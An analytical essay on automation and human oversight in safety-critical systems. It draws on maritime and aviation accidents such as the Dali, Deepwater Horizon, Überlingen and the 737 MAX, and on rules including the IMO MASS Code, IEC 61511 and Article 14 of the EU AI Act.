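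Serious engine damage is a weaker reason for a shutdown if the engine would run long enough to get the ship past a danger. The NTSB puts the cost of replacing the Baltimore bridge at at least $4.3 billion. Suppose running without cooling water was certain to destroy an engine worth $20 million (an invented figure). Even without counting the six deaths, keeping the engine running would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of destroying the bridge by more than about half a percentage point.

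In open water the same calculation can favour a shutdown, but the engine's protection system does not account for the ship's position. The NTSB's remedy is to remove this shutdown entirely. That is simple and gives the crew nothing to remember, but protecting the engine then depends on someone responding to the alarm, even at night in open water. Disarming the shutdown only in channels would protect the engine for more of the voyage, but the crew would have to remember to do it, and the *Dali*'s breakers and fuel pump show that a crew can leave equipment in the wrong setting for a long time.

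Neither remedy would work as well for low oil pressure. The crew of the *Dali* could not cancel a shutdown for low oil pressure, which makes sense if the engine would soon fail without oil. For that kind of fault, acting on the early warnings or having a second source of power is a better safeguard.

### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people on board died. The rig's detectors could have set off the general alarm automatically, but the system was set to show detections on a panel on the bridge, where someone had to decide whether to sound the alarm.

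Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told the official inquiry that managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. Transocean, which owned the rig, defended the setting as normal maritime practice. Survivors described explosions before any general alarm sounded.

On *Viking Sky* and the *Dali*, a machine acted before people could judge whether it should, whereas on Deepwater Horizon, a machine that could have warned everyone needed a person's approval first. The managers had a sensible reason for requiring approval, since waking more than a hundred people needlessly makes them tired and less likely to hurry next time. But people can die if a general alarm is late, which is far worse than losing some sleep, and the bridge crew had to make the decision while dealing with many gas alarms.

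Giving the crew a veto over this alarm would have worked better than requiring their approval. The detectors could have started a short countdown on the bridge, after which the general alarm would sound unless somebody cancelled it. A crew that was sure the alarm was false could still have cancelled it before it woke everyone, and the alarm would not have depended on an overwhelmed crew taking action.

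### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller told the airliner to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance system TCAS issued instructions for the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

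The aircraft could have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. The controller didn't know which TCAS instructions the crews had received, and he repeated his order to descend. He was handling two workstations alone while maintenance work had disabled some of his equipment. The airliner's crew had about 36 seconds between the TCAS instruction and the collision, and the rules and manuals of the time did not state clearly enough which instruction took priority.

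A crew followed the controller's order instead of the one from TCAS, and the result was a disaster. TCAS deserved priority because it had coordinated the two aircraft's manoeuvres, which the controller could not do without knowing what instructions each crew had received from it. This doesn't show that machines should generally outrank people. The weakness was already known, because two Japanese airliners had narrowly avoided a collision in January 2001 after a very similar conflict between a controller and TCAS. A crew cannot resolve such a conflict in half a minute, so somebody has to decide beforehand which instruction takes priority.

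### The 737 MAX and an override that did not last

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the crews struggled against software that acted on a false reading. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The software, MCAS, was meant to push the nose down when it was too high. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which air met the aircraft. On both flights the sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

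Pilots could override MCAS with a thumb switch that moved the nose back up, but if the false reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switch. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. To stop it permanently, the crew had to turn off the power to the motor that moves the tail, which they never did. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crew was also dealing with several other warnings.

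The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had issued guidance after the first crash. They cut the power but could not rebalance the aircraft with the hand wheel, probably because high speed had made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the power back on, and MCAS acted again.

An override therefore has to reverse the machine's last action, stop the machine from repeating it, and leave the person with a system they can control. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. The *Dali*'s six-second button relied on much the same assumption. In both cases, the fault that required a quick response also set off other alarms that made it harder to respond quickly.

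### What accidents leave out

Accident reports are useful for establishing how a failure happened. In Baltimore, investigators found that a label had kept a wire from fitting properly, and they traced the resulting failure through a breaker and a pump to the main engine. A single case like this can show that a danger is real and justify a simple remedy, such as changing a setting. It can also disprove a reassuring assumption, such as the belief that a crew with a cancel button has control.

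Reports are less reliable about why people acted as they did. In the web summary of its *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority says it was difficult to understand why the engineers took so long to start adding oil. It recommends recording sound in engine control rooms, which could have helped explain the delay. Similarly, the *Dali*'s recorder did not capture telephone calls between the bridge and the engine room. Hindsight also makes people's actions harder to understand, because a reader of the *Viking Sky* report already knows which four of the roughly 200 alarms that morning mattered.

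Accident reports also cannot show how often automatic shutdowns do more harm than good. Researchers would need to count all the shutdowns, including those that saved an engine and only delayed a voyage. The *Viking Sky* and *Dali* accidents could have happened whether one shutdown in a hundred or one in a million put a ship in serious danger. Designers would have to rethink all automatic shutdowns at the first rate, but at the second, removing them could wreck many engines and perhaps leave more ships adrift.

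Failures that do no damage rarely get a full investigation. On the evening of the *Viking Sky* rescue, a cargo ship two nautical miles away also lost power. It appears in the accident report mainly because one of the helicopters had to leave to help it. The *Dali* had two blackouts in port the day before it hit the bridge. Few people outside the company would have heard of the second one without the collision. The generator stopped because the maintenance pump had not restarted, and the same fault caused the final blackout after the ship left port.

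Successful interventions are even easier to miss. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same false reading. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit, and they cut the power to the tail motor, flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. They reported some of the symptoms to the maintenance staff, but not that they had needed to cut the power. The crew who flew the aircraft the next morning did not know that this had worked.

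## How rules and working practice keep people in charge

Investigators can recommend removing one shutdown from one engine model, but regulators also have to write rules for ships not yet built. The IMO's MASS Code, which has applied voluntarily since 1 July 2026, relies heavily on a human master who can step in. Fire-safety rules and industrial standards sometimes give people control in other ways, such as by having them decide months in advance what a machine may do.

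The Code covers little of the automation at sea today. IMO limits it to cargo ships, which excludes passenger ferries, although Morgan reports that IMO will consider including passenger ships as it gains experience. To count as a MASS, a ship must have autonomous or remotely operated technology that replaces or adds to the crew's work in controlling it. Enhanced automation alone is not enough, according to the Code's preamble. Older rules therefore still govern an automatic engine shutdown on a conventional ship like the *Dali*.

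### A master who may be ashore

Under the Code, every ship should have one human master who is responsible for it at all times. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time and each has enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

A ship's master is still responsible for the ship while asleep in a cabin, because the officer on watch follows the master's orders and calls for help when something unexpected happens. The Code gives a master ashore similar means of control. An autonomous navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved it. The master should receive alerts at all times, including one when conditions call for leaving the planned route. The override should be simple, take effect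 immediately and be independent of the system it controls.

The master approves the route but not each turn. If a fishing boat crosses the bow, the navigation system can change course on its own, though the master can override it. It is less clear what should happen when the only safe turn takes the ship outside its planned corridor, because the system should act in time to prevent a collision but should not modify the plan without approval. The sensible reading is that an emergency turn does not count as a change of plan. A designer would want the regulator to confirm this, because waiting for approval could use up the time available to avoid the collision.

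It is also unclear how rescues fit the rule that the master should be on board if anyone else is. A crewless cargo ship may have to rescue people from the water, and the Code provides for survivors to talk to the remote operations centre. Once they are aboard, the ship is carrying people while its master is still ashore. IMO presumably did not intend the rescue to break the rule, but the wording makes no exception.

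The Code also allows only one master per ship at a time, but it does not limit a master to one ship. A centre that operates several ships needs a staffing document for each and a combined plan approved by every flag state concerned. Operators should be able to pass one ship's alerts to a colleague, which would help when two ships need attention at once. The flag state has to judge how many ships are too many, with little research to guide it.

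gCaptain reports that IMO's earlier review of existing treaties had left open the master's legal role, the responsibilities of remote operators and liability for autonomous decisions. The Code addresses the master's role and the operators' duties. It does not settle who pays if a master ashore receives a late or misleading alert and the ship hits something.

### What remote operators must be able to do

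Remote operators should be at least as qualified as international rules require seafarers to be, and they should also be trained in remote operation. They should practise emergencies with any crew on board. They should also help test the system in realistic situations before it is certified, so they have a chance to find problems its designers missed.

The Code bars companies from giving remote operators any task that they cannot do safely and effectively from shore. On the ferry *Estelle*, the operator could tell passengers to throw a lifebuoy but could not throw one. If the Code covered such ferries, the company would have to put someone on board for tasks like this or show that it had another safe way of doing them.

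Under the Code, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control, but the Code doesn't specify how long that is. A single figure would be wrong for many ships, since a vessel in open water can wait longer than one approaching a bridge. But with no figure at all, a company and a flag state can agree that the time is ample without measuring how long operators take.

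Under the Code, the people managing an autonomous ship should also always be able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". This seems unrealistic given Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they don't practise, and taking over at short notice carries some risk even for a good seafarer.

### What the ship does when it reaches its limits

An autonomous ship has an *operational envelope*, the conditions in which the ship as a whole can operate safely. These may include the weather, the traffic and the quality of the radio link. Each autonomous or remotely operated system also has its own limits. The table shows what should happen when the ship leaves its envelope or a system exceeds its limits.

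| What has happened | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| One system is outside its limits, but the ship is not (*degraded state*) | A camera fogs up, but radar and other cameras are enough | The ship carries on |
| The ship is outside its envelope | The radio link to shore fails | The ship enters a *fallback state* chosen in advance and notifies its operators |
| The fallback state is not enough | The ship cannot hold its position | The company's contingency plan starts |

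Under the Code, each company defines its ship's limits and fallback states, which might include slowing down, holding position or anchoring. The Code also calls for anchoring equipment that can work remotely or autonomously in a fallback state.

Entering a fallback state can be an automated final decision. The system must be able to do this without approval, because the failure may be a loss of contact with the person who would give it. Lost contact can also prevent a master ashore from taking over, although the Code expects this to be "always" possible.

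People keep control by choosing the fallback states beforehand. The company must assess their risks and be able to test them, and a ship may need several independent ones. The form that accompanies the safety certificate has space for different fallback states in different parts of the voyage and for the order in which the ship should try them. The engine protection in the *Dali* worked the same way in open water and in front of a bridge. The form is an improvement because it prompts somebody to consider that difference before the ship sails.

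### Fires and other emergencies under the Code

When an emergency alarm sounds, the master and other designated operators should be able to take control until the emergency is over. They don't have to take control, so an automatic response can continue if it is working.

The fire provisions require the ship to have one means of detecting a fire and an independent means of confirming it. A camera could confirm a fire in seconds, rather than the minutes a runner needs, unless smoke blocks its view. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. This would warn the rest of the ship even if an overloaded operator failed to respond. On Deepwater Horizon, such a failure could leave everyone else uninformed.

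Operators on board and ashore should be able to start and stop every active fire-protection measure. The Code does not specify whether the ship may start one by itself. It calls for a warning on board before and during the release of an extinguishing agent, and for designers to take account of anyone who might be there.

### A voluntary code until 2032

Flag states can use the Code now, but IMO does not require them to. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, IMO expects to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

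The next step is to decide how countries will share their experience with the voluntary version. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the Maritime Safety Committee will re-establish a group to do this work at its December 2026 session, which runs from 14 to 18 December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026).

Countries' reports to IMO could matter as much as the wording of the final code. If they cover only accidents, IMO will learn little about cases where masters stepped in successfully or fallback states caused needless trouble. The Code already calls for ships to log automated decisions and keep the data for at least 30 days. That is long enough to investigate a collision, but a month of data from one ship may not include any serious takeovers. IMO would learn more if companies kept records of every intervention and fallback for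 the whole voluntary period.

### Gas that needs a human hand

Ships' engine rooms often have extinguishing systems that flood the space with carbon dioxide. At the concentration needed to put out a fire, the gas kills anyone still inside. The IMO's Fire Safety Systems Code therefore prohibits automatic release of gas unless the flag state permits it.

In spaces where people normally work, the crew need two separate controls to release carbon dioxide. The first opens the valve to the space, and only then can the second release the gas from its cylinders. An alarm must sound for at least 20 seconds before any gas arrives, or longer if people need more time to leave. Before releasing the gas, crews also close the ventilation, because gas can leak out of an open room, and do a head count, because a detector cannot confirm that everyone has left.

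An invented example shows why designers are wary of automatic release. Suppose each ship has one false release a year, someone is in the engine room a third of the time, and one in 20 of those people fails to get out. Across a thousand ships, false releases alone would kill about 17 people a year. Better detectors would reduce that number, but they would have to be extremely good before a captain would accept the risk.

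The international rules treat water very differently, even in the same room. Many ships must have local water systems that spray the places where fires are most likely to start, such as the top of an engine or a fuel purifier. If the engine room is sometimes unattended, these systems must be able to start automatically as well as by hand. The crew do not have to stop the engine, seal the room or leave it before the water starts.

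The machine has this authority because releasing water by mistake does little harm, not because it is better than a person at recognising a fire. The same reasoning supports releasing a vehicle deck's drenchers automatically.

On a ship with no one aboard, a false release of extinguishing gas would waste the gas but suffocate nobody, so a flag state might reasonably allow automatic release. But the gas could still endanger technicians who come aboard in port. The MASS Code therefore requires that people can safely isolate an extinguishing system, and check that they have done so, before entering a space.

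### Permission to switch off a protective system

Chemical plants depend on protective systems that act without human approval. For example, if the pressure in a reactor gets too high, a sensor signals a controller, which closes the feed valve. The international standard IEC 61511 covers such systems from the first study of a plant's hazards until the owner removes the equipment.

Engineers first work out what could go wrong and how much each protective function must reduce the risk. They set a reliability target for each function, write down what should trigger it and what state it should leave the plant in, and test it before use. Staff then repeat the tests regularly, because a valve that has not moved for years may be stuck.

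The plant is deliberately set up so that operators can shut it down more easily than they can prevent an automatic shutdown. They normally have a separate button that shuts it down whenever they are worried, but they need permission to prevent an automatic shutdown. After an automatic shutdown, the system normally keeps the plant in a safe state until someone resets it.

Staff sometimes have to *bypass* a protective function, which means temporarily preventing it from acting, to test or repair a sensor. The standard calls for keys or passwords to prevent unauthorised bypasses, and for a way to let operators know when one is active. The plant may keep running only if an analysis shows that other measures give enough protection during the bypass. The bypass should also have a time limit.

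That limit matters because a few days of bypass a year can nearly double the risk that a valve fails when it is needed. Suppose a valve has a 2 per cent chance of getting stuck each year, and staff test it annually. On average, it will fail about 1 per cent of the times it is needed. Carelessly leaving it bypassed for three and a half days a year adds almost another percentage point.

Ship operators could learn from this. Engineers on *Viking Sky* could change alarm limits without leaving a record, and some crews bypass alarm circuits altogether. A plant that follows the standard would have a record of who approved such a change, why, and when it should end. Its owner would also record how often each protective function acted and how many of those shutdowns were unnecessary. Researchers would need the same counts to judge whether automatic engine shutdowns do more harm than good.

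The comparison is limited because a chemical plant usually has a safe state that its engineers can name in advance, such as closing the feed and letting the reactor cool, while a ship under way may have no state that is safe everywhere. Permits can also become routine paperwork. If a supervisor signs every request without reading it, the plant has a record of its bypasses but little control over them.

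### Article 14 and emergency calls

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers to build high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

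Under the Act, AI systems are high-risk if they evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set those services' priorities. Software like Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alert fits this description. Article 14 does not require a dispatcher to approve every ambulance, so a service could let software send an ambulance at once if dispatchers could recall it and switch the software off, and if the Act's other requirements were met.

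These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Ambulance services can use the extra time to test whether such alerts help their dispatchers.

Article 14 might not have changed the Copenhagen result. It specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but Copenhagen's alerts hardly increased the number of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised. Even when overseers have full power to reject a system's advice, the system can fail because they don't use the advice when it is right.

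The AI Act has less direct influence on ships because marine equipment has its own EU legislation. Most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to AI in such equipment. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for marine equipment. Dispatchers ashore may therefore get a legal guarantee of oversight before ships' captains do.

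### Lavik–Oppedal

The Lavik–Oppedal ferries carry passengers across Norway's Sognefjord in about 20 minutes. The MASS Code does not cover passenger ferries, so the Norwegian authorities have to decide what is safe. It is unclear whether the automated crossings planned for autumn 2026 have begun. The ferry contract's first targets for sailing without human intervention apply only from 2027, so it is too early to judge how crews behave under them.

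The contract requires the operator to log every manual override, which implies that people can take over. The size of the crew and the exact division of authority between the bridge and the shore are less clear. That division matters in a disagreement, for instance if an officer wants to stop but a supervisor ashore can see another ferry close behind. The ferries would benefit from the MASS Code's rule that only one location can have control at a time and that everyone must be able to see which one it is.

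As noted earlier, the penalties in this contract might make crews hesitate. The targets for consecutive days without intervention are also stricter than they look. Suppose a ferry makes 30 crossings a day and a careful officer would intervene, at random, in one crossing out of 200. The chance of completing five days without intervention is about 47 per cent, and the chance of completing the 20 days required by 2034 is only 5 per cent. To have an even chance of completing 20 days, the officer could intervene only about once in 870 crossings.

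The system may improve enough to make the target reasonable. If it does not, the operator can meet the target only by trying repeatedly or by having officers who intervene less than they should. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration could reduce this pressure by having an independent reviewer examine each override and by not counting those that were sensible precautions. It would then still reward better automation without penalising an officer for slowing down because of a strange vibration.

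The target for departures is easier to reconcile with good oversight. Even at 80 per cent, crews could sail one departure in five by hand. On a ferry with 30 crossings a day, that leaves six for practice, which is probably more than Bainbridge would have hoped for. Crews would need to plan these crossings so that every officer gets some practice, including in bad weather.

### What makes human control meaningful

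Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s. They wanted to rule out arrangements in which a person presses a button without knowing what will happen. People have since applied the phrase to cars, medicine and ships, but they disagree about what it requires.

On one view, human control depends on conditions at the moment of action. Gunhild Sætren, for example, requires that the person have authority, awareness, time and a real ability to intervene. A captain with two minutes, a clear picture of the traffic and a working override has control in this sense, but a captain with six seconds on a dark bridge does not.

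In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader view of human control, with two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it and to the relevant facts around it. The second, *tracing*, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires someone to be able to intervene at the last second.

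The shutdown on the *Dali* met both conditions poorly. It responded to cooling-water pressure but not to the bridge ahead, which mattered far more to everyone on board. Responsibility for it was spread among a classification society's old rule, the first owner's request and the shipbuilder's settings, and it is hard to identify one person who understood what the shutdown could do to a ship near a bridge.

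Some maritime systems cannot meet the stricter requirement that a person control each action. Radio waves travel poorly through seawater, so uncrewed underwater vehicles often communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. A vehicle 15 kilometres away needs about 20 seconds to send a question and receive an answer, even if the operator replies instantly, and a vehicle under ice may have no contact at all. A warship may have little time to defend itself, since a missile that appears 25 kilometres away and travels at 900 metres a second arrives in 28 seconds. Critics conclude that human control over each action is unworkable for such systems.

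That argument succeeds against requiring people to approve every decision, but it does not show that they can have no meaningful control. The crew of a survey vessel can choose where its underwater vehicle may go, how long it may stay there and what it should do if it loses contact. Such limits give people real control only if they can predict fairly well what the machine will do within them. Without that condition, almost any set of limits could count as control. A survey vehicle's behaviour in an empty square kilometre of sea is much easier to predict than a weapon's in a crowded strait. Where people can neither intervene nor predict, Bainbridge may be right that nobody should build the system.

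### When an oversight rule protects a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the rules can make matters worse by giving a false appearance of safety. An agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Green would instead require agencies, before they use an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

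The *Dali*'s cancel button illustrates this objection. The classification society ABS accepted the engine's automatic shutdown because the crew could cancel it, although nobody could realistically expect them to press the button in time. If the rules had not accepted an override as a safeguard, somebody might have had to ask whether the engine needed this shutdown.

Two good points count against Green's argument, although they don't remove the problem. His evidence comes from government decisions such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend, where an official may not learn for years whether the algorithm was right. Oversight should work better where people can check the machine's output against what is actually happening in the time available. A dispatcher can ask the caller whether the patient is breathing, and a ship's officer can often look out of the window. Removing the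 person can also remove a safeguard, as shown by the crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft the day before its fatal flight.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The button on the *Dali* does not meet that standard, although it complied with the rule.

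They also spread the work over at least three layers. One person watches the system as it operates and can correct it at once. Others study its performance over days or weeks and redesign it, while compliance staff enforce regulations and contracts. This means a ship's captain is not the only safeguard against a bad design. But spreading the work can also make it unclear who is responsible, as it did on the *Dali*, so each person needs a clearly assigned task. The framework is also not binding on its own, so a regulator would still have to demand the evidence that Green wants.

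### Information, time, skill and authority

Gaube and colleagues say that effective oversight depends on human, technical and organisational factors, and stress that overseers must understand a problem and be able to act on it. In practice, an overseer needs information, time, skill and authority. The table assesses the rules and the ferry contract against these four requirements.

| | Information | Time | Skill | Authority |
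|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | Alerts and the state of each system | "Ample", with no figure | A seafarer's qualification and remote training | Override, while the link works |
| Gas-release rules | The crew must check who is inside | The crew choose the moment of release | Depends on drills | Normally no release without a person |
| IEC 61511 | Test records and active bypasses | Plenty beforehand, none during a shutdown | Competent staff at every stage | Free to stop the plant, restricted in bypassing protection |
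| EU AI Act | The system's limits and help in interpreting output | No figure | Training and competence | Disregard, reverse or stop |
| Lavik–Oppedal contract | Unclear | Unclear | Manual crossings can preserve it | Takeover, possibly at a cost |

Authority is the easiest of the four to put in a rule, because a regulator can require a stop button and an inspector can check for it. Time is the hardest. The 20 seconds in the gas rules are for people to leave the room, and none of the other rules gives an overseer a minimum time. IEC 61511 largely avoids the problem by having people make their decisions when there is no hurry.

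The MASS Code could address how long operators need to take control through its approval process, which already includes a plan for testing the ship and its operators. A flag state could ask the company to measure this time in the conditions it expects, including when the operator is tired or the alarm is unexpected. Suppose a ship in a certain channel will run aground two minutes after losing its steering, and one operator in ten needs three minutes to respond. The flag state could then require an officer on the bridge, a tug alongside or an automatic fallback, but it should not accept a cosmetic change to the override button instead.
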